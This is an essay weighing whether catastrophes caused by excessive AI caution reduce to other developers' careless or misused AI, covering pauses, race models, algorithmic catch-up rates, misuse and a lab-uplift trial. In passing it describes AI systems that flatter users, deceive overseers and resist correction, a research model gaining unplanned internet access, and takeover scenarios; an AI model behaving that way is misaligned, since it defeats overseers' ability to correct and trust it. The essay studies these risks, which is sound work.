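# Whether catastrophes from AI overcaution reduce to someone else's incautious AI

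## Two ways to misjudge AI risk, and the claim that one depends on the other

Artificial intelligence could do people a great deal of good, but some of the researchers who build it think it could also lead to human extinction. People who take both possibilities seriously still disagree about how fast companies and governments should move. Whoever sets the pace can err in two ways. Undercaution is building or deploying AI with less care or delay than its actual dangers warrant. Overcaution is restraining AI more, or for longer, than those dangers warrant. A single developer, a state or the whole world can be overcautious.

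People who fear extinction from AI commonly think undercaution is a far worse mistake than overcaution. Critics object that too much restraint can also end in catastrophe, most obviously when careful developers stand aside and someone reckless builds the technology instead. The usual reply is that recklessness causes the damage in that case, so undercaution is still the deadlier mistake. This reply has some intuitive appeal, but whether it succeeds depends on how overcaution leads to catastrophe, which can happen in more than one way.

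### Alignment and the two errors

Alignment is the work of making AI reliably pursue the aims its builders intended, and misaligned AI pursues other aims. A familiar, mild example is a chatbot that learns to flatter its users because it was trained on their approval. The serious worry is misalignment in a system more capable than its overseers, which could hide the fault and resist correction. Opinions differ enormously about alignment difficulty, which is how much work it takes to align powerful AI. Chris Olah, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, compared the possible levels of difficulty to a range of projects, with building a steam engine towards the easy end and settling P versus NP, a notorious question in theoretical computer science, towards the hard end.

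*Ten Levels of AI Alignment Difficulty*, an essay by AI governance researcher Sammy Martin, divides the same range by which technique would be enough. At level 1, AI systems pose no great danger unless somebody trains them towards bad goals. At level 2, developers also have to correct the system with human feedback across many kinds of situation, which they already know how to do. By level 6, systems deceive their overseers even when the feedback is perfect, and developers need tools that detect deception in the systems' internal workings. At level 8, a system's abilities jump so suddenly that experiments on weaker systems no longer help. At level 10, no method can align a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human.

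The same policy can be undercautious at level 8 and overcautious at level 2. Martin argues that, at the extreme, a strategy that is beneficial and even necessary in an easy world can cause an existential catastrophe in a hard one. Both definitions therefore refer to the actual dangers rather than what anyone believed about them, so a developer can act sensibly on the evidence and still turn out to have been too careful or too careless.

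Dickens (2026), in *If AI alignment is only as hard as building the steam engine*, describes a case of undercaution. The leading developer knows how to align a superintelligence, and the work is comparatively easy but takes time. Fearing that a competitor will get there first, the developer skips the work, and the superintelligence kills everyone. Dickens deliberately sets the story at the easy end of Olah's range to show that easy alignment doesn't prevent catastrophe if developers skip the work. An early steam-powered vehicle had a similar omission. Nicolas-Joseph Cugnot built it in 1769 without brakes and allegedly drove it into a wall, but engineers could learn from that and add brakes to the next one.

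Overcaution can occur when alignment is just as easy but the policy is different. Martin, Bullock and Katzke (2024), in *Analysis of Global AI Governance Strategies*, cite a plan for a 20-year worldwide moratorium on the most advanced AI. If governments adopted it when two years of diligent work with existing methods would have made the technology safe, and nothing else about the technology called for a longer wait, the other eighteen years would be overcaution. The governments might have had excellent reasons at the start, and they might never learn that they had waited too long, because nobody would have built the system that could show it.

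### Mass death and existential catastrophe

An existential catastrophe is human extinction or a permanent loss of most of humanity's prospects, so it need not kill many people. Martin and colleagues rank extinction and permanent futures of net suffering as the outcomes a strategy should most avoid. Just below these, they place an authoritarian surveillance state that can never be removed, even if most people's lives in it are worth living.

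Mass death also happens every year without any existential catastrophe. Carlsmith (2026), in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, puts the toll at about 60 million deaths a year, or 0.75% of some 8 billion people. If aligned superintelligence would cure disease and reverse ageing, a needless ten-year delay would result in several hundred million deaths, and could do so without harming humanity's long-run prospects.

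Carlsmith also gives a second, much smaller figure, a yearly chance of about 0.1% that something other than AI, such as a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic, causes an existential catastrophe. This background risk accumulates for as long as a delay lasts. Transition risk is the one-off chance that the arrival of very powerful AI ends in existential catastrophe. Both figures for the losses from waiting are rough, especially the second, but they measure different losses, and a person can care a great deal about one and little about the other.

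How the two errors compare depends partly on ethics. On a person-affecting view, only the interests of people who already exist count, and for them an early death from heart disease is as final as one caused by AI. On an impersonal view, the generations who might come later count too, which makes extinction far worse than any number of ordinary deaths. In a 2003 paper, the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued from the impersonal view that even very long technological delays can be worthwhile if they lower existential risk. His *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) takes the person-affecting view and favours much shorter delays. So a critic who says that overcaution "ends in catastrophe" may mean that many existing people will die early or that humanity will go extinct, and a reply to one claim may not answer the other.

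### The asymmetry and the exchange over it

The asymmetry is the view that the expected harm from undercaution is much greater than the expected harm from overcaution. The usual justification is that extinction can't be undone, whereas people who discover they have waited too long can stop waiting. A world that pauses unnecessarily for ten years loses that time, but it can still develop the technology afterward.

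Let *V* be the value of humanity's whole future, *u* the chance that some piece of undercaution forfeits it, and *d* the value lost through a delay. The asymmetry holds if *uV* is much greater than *d*. On the impersonal view, *V* is so large that this is true even when *u* is small. Carlsmith has this reasoning in mind when he discusses opponents of restraint who admit that humanity might not survive without it. For scenarios where it would not, he writes, their position amounts to "our plan is to die". But he also takes the harm of waiting into account, and criticises advocates who would hold AI back over a 1% risk of misalignment without asking how fast that risk is falling, since background risk continues in the meantime.

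The inequality includes only the loss from waiting as a harm of overcaution. If overcaution also carries some chance *o* of forfeiting the future, its total loss is *d* + *oV*. The size of *V* then no longer favours either side, because it multiplies both *o* and *u*, and the asymmetry depends on whether *o* is much smaller than *u*.

An exchange in the comments on the analysis by Martin, Bullock and Katzke addresses this missing term. The analysis compares three strategies for governing transformative AI, roughly AI that can replace a human remote worker at any economically or scientifically relevant task. Under Cooperative Development, regulation helps trustworthy developers, who use their systems to defend everyone against dangerous ones, stay ahead. Under Strategic Advantage, the United States and its allies race to be first. Under a Global Moratorium, countries jointly slow or halt work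 above a certain level of capability. The analysis favours cooperation when alignment is easy and there is plenty of time, and a moratorium when alignment is very hard and time is short.

One commenter objected that cooperation is better than a moratorium only if alignment is extremely likely to be easy, because the downside of misalignment is so much larger than that of a moratorium. This is the usual justification for the asymmetry. In a footnote, the commenter made an exception for a moratorium with a reasonable probability of permanently preventing friendly AI. The exception follows from the same justification, since a permanent delay can't be reversed.

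Martin replied that the analysis judges each strategy as if alignment difficulty and timelines were known. With proper probability distributions over both, he wrote, a moratorium would probably look better than it does in the analysis. He also agreed that misaligned AI or catastrophic misuse has a much larger downside than a *successful* moratorium. He disagreed about moratoriums that fail. A country that attempts one may lose its lead time over the next country. Somebody else could then build catastrophically misaligned AI, and the defence that the leading country could have developed would not exist. Martin wrote that this outcome has "just as large a downside". He thinks a half-successful moratorium is the worst case of all if alignment is feasible.

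Martin's reply shows that defenders of the asymmetry cannot simply assume *o* is zero, since an extinction that follows a failed moratorium is as bad as any other. But "just as large" describes the size of the loss, while the asymmetry is about expected loss, which depends equally on probability. Martin gave no estimate of how often an attempted moratorium would end in extinction, and the asymmetry would still hold if it rarely did.

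### The reduction claim

A defender of the asymmetry can also reply without estimating *o*. The defender can accept every step of Martin's story but deny that it counts against caution, because the AI that did the damage belonged to someone else, who was careless. The general form of this reply is the reduction claim, which holds that catastrophes that follow from overcaution come about through misaligned or misused AI built by less careful actors. A less careful actor is a developer or state that takes fewer precautions than the cautious one, whether from haste, disbelief or indifference. Misuse is harm that people do on purpose with AI that does what they ask.

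As an argument for the asymmetry, it runs as follows.

1. Delay by itself destroys nothing.
2. When a catastrophe follows from overcaution, the destroying agent is another actor's AI, misaligned or misused.
3. That actor built or released the AI without due care.
4. So the catastrophe belongs to undercaution.
5. So the asymmetry stands.

The first three lines are about how catastrophes happen, and facts or plausible scenarios can refute them. The fourth assigns the loss to one of the two errors. The fifth returns to expected costs, and whether it follows from the first four is a separate question from whether they are true.

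Delay itself destroys nothing, just as postponing an operation does not itself kill the patient; the disease does. Bostrom uses a similar comparison for the opposite purpose. He argues that developing superintelligence is like risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise be fatal, and he rejects the more common comparison with Russian roulette, in which a player who declines to play is perfectly safe. A defender of the reduction claim can agree that the disease causes the death, but premise 2 requires the disease to be another actor's AI, and in Bostrom's comparison it is mostly old age.

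The third premise conflates two standards. "Less careful" compares one actor with another, while "without due care" compares an actor's precautions with those the dangers warrant. If the cautious developer is overcautious, a rival can take fewer precautions and still take enough. Some transition risk may remain even with due care, so the rival could cause a catastrophe through bad luck. That catastrophe would come from another actor's AI, as premise 2 requires, even though no actor was undercautious.

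Misuse challenges the premise in a different way. A government that obtains obedient AI and uses it to make its rule permanent may have been very careful, for its own purposes. To count this as undercaution, a defender of the premise has to say that due care includes keeping such AI away from such governments. It is reasonable to apply that standard to a company that sells to a dictator or lets its models be stolen, but odd to apply it to a dictator who builds the system himself.

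### A test for whether a route reduces

To test whether a route from overcaution to catastrophe reduces to someone else's incautious AI, we can keep the overcaution exactly as it is, remove every less careful actor's AI, and ask whether the catastrophe still happens. If it doesn't, the route reduces. If it does, the reduction claim is false for that route.

Martin's failed moratorium fits the claim that catastrophes from overcaution depend on someone else's incautious AI. Without the other country's misaligned AI, the country that paused would not have lost its lead to anyone, and the world would survive. A nuclear war in the fifteenth year of a needless moratorium is a counterexample, provided that no AI helped to start it, because removing incautious AI would not prevent the war.

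The removal test has the same form as the "but for" test that lawyers use for causation, and the same well-known limitation. Many events have two necessary causes. Suppose a developer with a two-year lead pauses for five years without good reason, and a rival overtakes it and releases misaligned AI. Suppose also that the first developer would have had defences ready in time if it had not paused. Removing the rival's AI would prevent the catastrophe, so the route passes the test, but removing the pause would prevent it too. Someone who ran the test by removing the overcaution and keeping the rival's carelessness would therefore attribute the same disaster to overcaution.

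Suppose instead that alignment were so hard that nobody could have built trustworthy defences, with or without the pause. The rival's AI would then destroy the world either way. This route also passes the removal test, even though the pause made no difference to the outcome. (It would also be hard to call the pause overcautious in such a world, which is why Martin adds the proviso that alignment is feasible.) Passing the test therefore shows that another actor's AI was necessary for the catastrophe, but not that the overcaution was unnecessary. The step from premise 4 to premise 5 depends heavily on this difference.

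### Four classes of route

The routes differ in what does the destroying, and sorting them that way gives four classes.

In one class of catastrophe from overcaution, the harm comes from another actor's misaligned AI and would not happen without it. The standard example is in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which considers what would happen if one company paused to put safety measures in place while others pressed on without strong ones. The result could be a less safe world, because "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" and the responsible ones would lose their ability to do safety research. Anthropic adds that this situation has not yet arisen. AI Impacts' earlier *Let's think about slowing down AI* reports a version of the worry in which criticism from safety advocates mostly discourages the friendliest and most careful companies, so the reckless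 ones build advanced AI first.

In another class of cases, the catastrophe comes from another actor misusing AI that works as intended. Carlsmith worries that efforts at restraint could unwisely cede ground to authoritarian regimes. One of them might take the lead while democracies hold back, and use obedient AI to entrench itself permanently. Such cases also pass the removal test, since the takeover would not happen without that regime's AI. They may deserve more attention than they get in discussions of extinction. *Ten Levels of AI Alignment Difficulty* points out that the easier alignment is, the bigger a problem misuse becomes in relative terms. A long pause for alignment's sake is also most likely to be overcautious when alignment is easy, and a rival's AI then has a fair chance of doing exactly what the rival wants.

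A third class involves the cautious actor's own later AI. The usual mechanism is an overhang, in which computing power and algorithms accumulate during a pause and allow a sudden jump in capabilities when it ends. Martin and colleagues describe how this could happen if a moratorium stops the most advanced AI research while chip-making continues. When the restrictions lift, developers run new algorithms on much faster chips, and capabilities may rise too quickly for anyone to check them. This could happen even if nobody else had AI, because the system that goes wrong belongs to the people who paused. A defender might answer that they were careless when they resumed. Even if so, the same actor made both errors, and there is no less careful actor to blame.

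In the last class, no AI causes the destruction. For example, an engineered pandemic might kill everyone during a delay, when aligned AI would have helped to stop it. *AI pause will likely backfire* argues that the machinery for enforcing a global pause would unacceptably raise the risk of permanent worldwide tyranny. Deaths from diseases that AI would have cured also belong here, though they are mass death without existential catastrophe. All of these cases fail the removal test. But if the people who engineered the pandemic had expert help from a carelessly released model, and could not have succeeded without it, the case is one of misuse and passes.

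Bostrom lists fourteen ways in which a pause, or the push for one, could backfire, and they fall into several of these classes.

Which classes matter most depends on who is doing the restraining. Under unilateral restraint, one developer slows down alone. Less careful actors are by definition still at work, so both kinds of harm from another's AI are possible. The pause is also likely to be short. Bostrom observes that it ends once a competitor catches up, and he puts current leads at a few months, which leaves little time for an overhang to build or for background risk to accumulate. Under collective restraint, all serious competitors slow down together. If that restraint were complete, nobody less careful would be left to build AI. Every catastrophe that followed would come from the restrained actors' own later AI or from no AI at all, so the reduction claim would be false of each one.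 An agreement that binds most countries but misses a few can last long enough for the slow dangers to accumulate while the least cooperative states keep building.

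## A less careful developer builds misaligned AI first

Carlsmith distinguishes two ways a careful developer can slow down alone, which differ in whether they give a rival the chance to overtake. A developer "burns a lead" if it uses its lead time to work on safety and speeds up again before anyone passes it. This gives nobody the chance to overtake unless the developer misjudges how long its lead is. A developer "drops out of the race" if it slows or stops even though it will fall behind, which does give rivals that chance.

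### From a pause to a disaster

Dropping out ends in catastrophe only if four things happen. First, the careful developer slows down for longer than its lead lasts. Second, a rival becomes able to build AI that could overpower people if misaligned. Third, the rival's precautions are too weak for AI that capable, so the system it builds is misaligned. Fourth, nobody has safer AI strong enough to stop it.

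The lack of defences matters as much as the rival's carelessness. Holden Karnofsky compares AI development to a race through a minefield, where every racer wants to be ahead, moving too fast may set off a mine, and a single mine could endanger everyone. Standing still therefore protects nobody. Karnofsky hopes that careful developers will collectively always be able to contain careless ones, either by stopping them from deploying misaligned systems or by stopping those systems from doing catastrophic damage. Much of this work would need powerful AI. Safe systems could find and patch security holes before a hostile system exploited them, help governments look for dangerous projects, and speed up alignment research. A misaligned system would also have more trouble making money or gaining allies if it had to compete with safe systems of similar ability. If the careful developers have stopped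 building, they may have no system strong enough to do any of this.

The harm done when a less careful developer overtakes a more careful one depends on the difference in risk between them. In Carlsmith's invented example of two countries, the chance of extinction is 50% if your country builds superintelligence first, 60% if the competitor does, and 10% if neither rushes. If your country drops out while the competitor rushes on, the risk rises by only ten percentage points, from 50% to 60%. An overcautious developer's own risk would be much lower than 50%, since its AI was safe enough to build, or nearly so. If that risk were 2% and the competitor's were still 60%, dropping out would add 58 points.

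### Rules that only the careful obey

A developer may drop out because of its own scruples or because of a badly made law. Karnofsky writes in *We're Not Ready* (2023) that the world would pause if it were up to him, but that he is much less sure about a "partial pause". He worries that regulation could have so many loopholes, or so little enforcement, that it works largely as an honour system. People concerned about the risks might then leave AI development completely, while less concerned people race ahead. He also worries that some countries could pause while others don't, and that many researchers would move to the countries that don't.

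Suppose four equally productive developers are building AI. Two spend 30% of their effort on safety and two spend 5%, so the average is 17.5%. If a loosely enforced rule leads only the two more careful developers to stop, the average among those still building falls to 5%, even though nobody has become more careless.

Karnofsky thinks even a partial pause could be good. An example is a moratorium on larger training runs, passed by the US legislature with broad public support, which he thinks would probably be good even if enforcement was weak at home and had made no progress abroad. It would send other countries a strong signal about how serious the threat was. He would consider a pause bad if it relied on executive orders that the next administration was likely to overturn, with spotty enforcement and no effect on hardware or algorithms. He has little confidence in either judgement. Careful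 developers who drop out could also still do safety research, which would offset some of the harm from losing them at the frontier. Carlsmith notes that they could put more of their resources into this research and give the results away, though they would be working behind the frontier.

### Why a rival cuts corners

The rival's carelessness, treated so far as a fixed trait, may depend on how the race is going. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe's *Safety Not Guaranteed* (2022), from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), presents a mathematical model of two states racing for a risky technology. Both learn more about the technology over time, and at each step a state can deploy what it has or wait until it understands the risks better. Deploying early may win the race, but it may also cause a disaster that harms both states and that both consider worse than losing.

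The main result depends on how hostile the states are and how capable the laggard is. If they are only moderately hostile, or the laggard is not very capable, the laggard won't use the risky technology unless it catches up with the leader. A leader that pauses long enough for this to happen therefore creates a new danger, much as in the overtaking story. If the states are highly hostile and the laggard is close behind, the laggard gambles on unsafe technology while it is still behind. Once it catches up, it has less reason to gamble and the shared risk falls, so a leader in those conditions could make the race safer by giving up some of its lead.

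I don't put much weight on this second possibility when the rival doesn't believe in the danger. The states in the model know that a disaster is possible and fear it more than defeat. Carlsmith points out that a real actor may think alignment risks are imaginary and rush ahead whatever others do, and drawing level wouldn't make such a rival more careful. The leader in the model also keeps learning while it waits, but a developer that has dropped out may not.

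Stafford and colleagues also found that sharing safety research can fail to reduce risk, or even increase it, when competitors are holding back from the riskiest technologies. Making those technologies somewhat safer can tempt the competitors to deploy them.

### How difficult alignment has to be

A less careful rival builds misaligned AI only if it skips safety work that alignment requires. Suppose alignment requires *d* months of safety work between reaching a dangerous level of capability and deploying a system at that level, and that the careful developer does *c* months of this work and the rival does *r*. The careful developer was overcautious only if *d* is less than *c*, and the rival's AI is misaligned only if *r* is less than *d*. Overcaution can therefore lead to this catastrophe only if *r* < *d* < *c*.

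Suppose the careful developer works on alignment for 60 months and the rival for 6. If alignment takes 24 months, the careful developer was overcautious and the rival's AI is misaligned. If it takes 120, the rival's AI is still misaligned, but the careful developer was not overcautious, because it needed to wait even longer. If it takes only 3, the careful developer waited far too long, but the rival also did enough work to align its AI, so the danger is misuse instead.

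The range is narrower still if the question is whether the extra caution made any difference. Suppose the careful developer has a lead of *L* months, so that the rival reaches the dangerous level in month *L* and deploys in month *L* + *r*. A developer that took exactly as much care as necessary would deploy in month *d*. It could have defences running before the rival's system appeared only if *d* < *L* + *r*. As long as *c* is longer than that, the overcaution made the difference only when *r* < *d* < *L* + *r*, a window exactly as wide as the lead. With a lead of 4 months, the rival deploys in month 10 and the cases look like this:

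| Months of work needed (*d*) | Was a 60-month pause overcautious? | The rival's AI in month 10 | Could a developer taking exactly enough care have deployed first? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Yes | Aligned with the rival's aims | Yes |
| 8 | Yes | Misaligned | Yes |
| 24 | Yes | Misaligned | No |
| 120 | No | Misaligned | No |

The needless part of the pause deprived the world of its defences only if *d* is 8 months. If *d* is 24 months, the rival would have destroyed both the world and its defences anyway.

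How likely *d* is to fall in the window depends on one's beliefs about how hard alignment is. For illustration, suppose *d* is between 1 and 1,000 months, with every tenfold range equally likely. Among cases where the 60-month pause was overcautious, the rival's AI would be misaligned about 56% of the time, but the overcaution would have changed the outcome only about 12% of the time. With a lead of 27 months instead of 4, the 12% rises to about 42%.

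These assumptions are crude, and they don't all bias the result in the same direction. Weaker AI could provide useful defences before the strongest systems were ready, so the careful developer's absence might matter in more cases than the window covers. Safety methods the careful developer published might let the rival achieve more in its six months. A hurried rival might also choose a design that is harder to align, in which case *d* would differ between the two developers.

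### How fast a paused leader loses its lead

AI developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less computing power, or compute. Carlsmith uses a 2024 estimate by Ho and colleagues that the compute needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. A rival with 10% of the leader's compute can match a paused leader once the compute needed has fallen tenfold, which takes about 3.3 halvings, or 27 months. A rival with 1% needs about 6.6 halvings, or 53 months. If the compute needed falls by a factor of *g* each year and the rival has a share *s* of the leader's compute, the rival catches up after ln(1/*s*) / ln *g* years.

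The newest estimate is slightly lower. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, pools four estimates and gets a yearly improvement of about 2.5 times (0.92 in natural logarithms). He focuses mainly on the compute needed to run a model, because he asks how many automated researchers a fixed stock of chips could support. But a rival that wants to catch up usually has to train its own model.

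Recent estimates of the rate of algorithmic progress in training are mostly higher. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), a review by Anson Ho, gives a best guess of 10 times a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* puts the rate at roughly 16 to 60 times a year. It tracks the least compute anyone has used to match an existing level of capability, which is close to what a rival would be doing if it were trying to catch up with a leading developer that had paused.

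| Estimate | Yearly fall in compute needed | Halving time | Catch-up with 10% of the leader's compute | Catch-up with 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues (2024), as used by Carlsmith | 2.8 times | 8 months | 27 months | 53 months |
| Tadepalli, mainly for running models | 2.5 times | 9 months | 30 months | 60 months |
| Epoch AI, low end | 2 times | 12 months | 40 months | 80 months |
| Epoch AI, best guess | 10 times | 3.6 months | 12 months | 24 months |
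| Epoch AI, high end | 50 times | 2.1 months | 7 months | 14 months |
| MIRI, high end | 60 times | 2 months | 7 months | 13 months |

Epoch AI's best guess is less than half of Carlsmith's figures. The evidence hardly justifies an estimate more precise than "somewhere between half a year and a few years" for a rival with a tenth of the compute, and Ho himself calls the evidence "pretty shoddy". *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, also reports estimates from 3 to 60 times a year.

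The calculation holds the rival's compute fixed, but in practice that compute would grow. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Anthropic's spending on compute is growing about fourfold a year and OpenAI's about threefold. If a rival tripled its compute every year while the requirement fell tenfold, the two factors would multiply, and a rival that started with 10% would catch up in about 8 months. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), a mathematical model of how fast to develop AI, has compute quadrupling in a year in its main scenario, so a developer that starts a year behind can repeat the leader's path with one eighth of its compute instead of one half.

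A rival can also learn from the leader's models. In distillation, developers train a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, an early language model that kept 97% of the larger model's capabilities with about 3% of the training compute. A leader that pauses training but keeps selling access to its best model may therefore help its rivals catch up.

Rivals could also take longer to catch up. Carlsmith expects progress in algorithms to slow if a pause reduces research and the compute available for experiments, though automated research could speed it up. Some improvements mostly benefit developers with plenty of compute. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 88% of its estimated efficiency gains to two changes whose benefits grow with scale: the switch from an older design, the LSTM, to the transformer, and a better balance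 between model size and training data. Epoch AI describes one of the paper's comparisons, in which a modern transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as an LSTM in a tiny training run and 26 times as efficient in a run thirty times larger. A rival with 1% of the leader's compute would miss some of that benefit. However, the experiments were very small, and the researchers had to extrapolate across about five orders of magnitude to reach realistic models.

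Even a correct catch-up time measures only how long the rival takes to match the paused leader. If the leader stopped well short of dangerous capability, the rival's models would still have to improve further to become dangerous, and the rival would have no stronger model to imitate.

### Leads in late 2026

The leading American companies are very close in capability. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* reports that in September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 166 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests of ability, while Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164. Epoch AI found in May that an average gap of 8 points corresponded to about four months, so 2 points are worth roughly a month.

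The four-month gap in that comparison was between the best closed models, which companies keep on their own computers, and the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The same gap was three months in October 2025. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a lag of 6 to 7 months for cyber capabilities in October 2026. *How far behind are open models?* found that the lag depended on the test, at 4 to 6 months on public tests and 8 to 10 months on private ones, whose questions developers can't see in advance.

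China's lag behind the US is harder to estimate. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports a Bloomberg Intelligence analysis that put the performance gap at 6% in June, down from an average of 10% to 15% over the previous year. In October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put it at around 3%, though China Daily is a state newspaper. In late November, Ahmed's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (2026) warned that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind because of export controls and a crackdown on distillation. A percentage gap in test scores doesn't translate directly into months, so these reports may conflict less than they seem to.

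The number of rivals matters, as well as how far behind they are. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) contrasts three leading American developers with a changing group of dozens in China. An American company that dropped out would leave two close competitors at home and many more abroad, and an agreement with one of them would have little effect on the rest.

All of these comparisons cover only released models. But if leads really are between one and ten months, a single company's overcaution can deprive the world of defences for only about that long. The period would be longer if all US companies stopped together and the nearest foreign rival had much less compute.

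### Whether the followers take fewer precautions

A developer can be behind in AI without being careless. The best-known independent comparison of developers' safety practices is the AI Safety Index from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation that campaigns on AI risk. In July 2025 its reviewers gave Anthropic a C+, OpenAI a C and Google DeepMind a C−. Meta and Elon Musk's company xAI got Ds, and the Chinese developers Zhipu AI and DeepSeek failed. This is roughly the pattern the overtaking story requires, since the developers behind the leaders got lower grades.

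The index is weaker evidence about China than the grades suggest. Companies score higher for publishing their policies and regulating themselves, and the institute acknowledged that both are less common in China, where companies must also follow government rules on AI. More importantly, no company got better than a D for its plans to keep very powerful AI under control. If the leaders' efforts fall short of what alignment needs, *c* is less than *d*. A leader that paused would then not be overcautious, although a careless rival could still overtake it.

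A more concrete difference in care is whether a developer releases its model's weights, since it can't take them back. Barnett classes the release of a catastrophically dangerous model as almost impossible to reverse. He notes that a model may take 10,000 or 100,000 specialised chips to train but can run on a few. If a released model turned out to be misaligned, its developer could not simply switch it off. A follower that publishes its weights therefore gives up a safeguard that a closed developer keeps, even if both do the same amount of alignment work.

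### Developers that held back

A few developers have already held back models unilaterally. In 2021 Google demonstrated LaMDA, a conversational model, but did not open it to the public. The Wall Street Journal later reported that executives had resisted proposals to release a chatbot, partly because it did not meet the company's standards for safety and fairness. Two engineers behind the project left and founded a start-up, Character.AI. Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 and, by its own account, chose to use it for safety research instead of releasing it. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and Google and Anthropic released chatbots the following March.

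This resembles the start of the overtaking story. Two developers waited, a competitor went ahead, and some people who disliked waiting left for a company where they could move faster. But it isn't clear that OpenAI was much less careful. It finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and tested it for more than six months before releasing it. Anthropic also didn't lose its place permanently, since by September 2026 it was only 2 points behind OpenAI on Epoch AI's index.

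OpenAI's pauses in 2026 affected training as well as release. Axios reported in August that the company would halt some reinforcement learning (in which a model learns from rewards) for two weeks. In *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, OpenAI described a second pause from 20 September to 1 October. The company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models after a research model gained limited access to the internet.

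OpenAI's competitors kept working while it paused. In mid-September, between the two pauses, Associated Press' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026) described the United States and China as racing to build more powerful models while expressing concerns of their own. Yet OpenAI did not visibly fall behind. GPT-6 Astra was at the top of Epoch AI's index that week, and by mid-November Epoch AI was testing a newer OpenAI model, GPT-6.2 Astra, alongside Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. The two pauses lasted less than four weeks in total, so OpenAI gave up a short lead at most, and its experience is weak evidence of what would happen to a developer that stopped for a year.

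The chatbot cases are not much better as a test. No AI system in 2022 could have overpowered anyone, so the world didn't need defences against a misaligned one, and nobody learned whether the precautions taken by the first company to release would have been enough. It is also unclear whether Google made the race worse by holding back. If it had released a chatbot in 2021, the rush to build competing products might have started a year earlier.

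## Misuse and authoritarian control of AI that works as intended

If a hurried rival still does enough safety work to align its AI, the danger comes from what its builders want. Suppose again that alignment takes between 1 and 1,000 months of safety work, with every tenfold range equally likely, and that the rival does six months. It then gets obedient AI about 26% of the time. That figure rises to 39% if the work takes at most 100 months, and to 78% if it takes at most 10. Misuse therefore makes up a larger share of the danger when alignment is easier.

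A well-aligned AI will refuse a stranger who asks for a weapon if its builders intended it to. But the same alignment methods work for builders with bad intentions, and anyone who can retrain a model can give it new aims. *Extreme power concentration*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that solving alignment would give immense power to whoever controls the AI, because they would need other people less and less.

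A rough estimate from 2023 suggests that this danger is about as great as misalignment. *Non-loss of control AGI-related catastrophes are out of control too* assumes that artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI as capable as people in all areas) arrives by 2070, and estimates a 5.7% chance of an existential catastrophe in which people lose control of the AI and a 6.0% chance of one in which they don't. The second figure covers more than deliberate misuse, and both rest on single best guesses. In the same model, catastrophes without loss of control are more common but easier to recover from. About 36% of them are existential, compared with 63% of those in which people lose control.

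### Careless releases, malicious builders and careful dictatorships

People who blame these catastrophes on "incautious AI" run together three cases that differ in who, if anyone, was careless.

In a careless release, a company publishes a capable model without adequate safeguards and terrorists use it to make a weapon. Overcaution contributes if a more careful developer has withdrawn, so that customers turn to the badly protected model, or if defenders lack the tools that the careful developer would have built. The reduction claim is right if the terrorists could not have succeeded without the model, because the attack then depended on a careless release. If textbooks and a search engine would have been enough, the claim fails because the attack would have happened anyway.

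A malicious builder makes or retrains AI to do harm. Removing that AI prevents the catastrophe, but the builder wasn't careless, since they intended the harm. Often someone else was careless earlier, such as a company that let thieves copy its model. A small group would probably depend on such a lapse because training the most advanced models is so expensive, but a hostile state with its own chips and researchers would not.

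A dictatorship that thoroughly tests and guards its AI before using it to make its rule permanent may not be careless. *Alignment to evil* describes the general problem, in which an organisation that solves the rest of alignment can choose what a superintelligence will aim at, and one that answers to an authoritarian may choose badly for everyone else. This case passes the removal test too, but the regime was less careful than an overcautious democracy only in that it didn't wait as long.

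The careful dictatorship is therefore a counterexample to the claim that catastrophes from overcaution happen through incautious AI. Changing "incautious" to "incautious or misused" would cover this case, but the claim would then no longer imply that anyone took too few precautions. The argument for the asymmetry depends on that implication to attribute these catastrophes to undercaution.

### How much AI helps attackers

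A careless release passes the removal test only if the model gave the attackers help they needed. Most of the good evidence on this concerns biology.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. In the summer of 2025, they spent eight weeks in a laboratory, working alone on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. One group could use the internet, and the other could also use large language models (LLMs), the AI behind chatbots, from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the classifiers that normally screen for dangerous requests.

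Four of the 77 people with LLMs (5.2%) completed the three central tasks, compared with five of the 76 without them (6.6%). So few people finished that the result is compatible with LLMs greatly reducing the completion rate or more than doubling it. Pooling the tasks, the researchers estimated that LLMs made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, but the 95% interval (0.74 to 2.62) includes no effect. The LLM group did get further, and was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps they tracked. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource.

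Part of the explanation may be that laboratory work depends on practical skill that no text can teach, which better models would not change much. But *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues, 2026) found from the transcripts that the models had often given the novices wrong advice, and that models from 2026 give more accurate advice. The trial therefore probably understates what a novice could do with a current model, though nobody can tell by how much without running it again.

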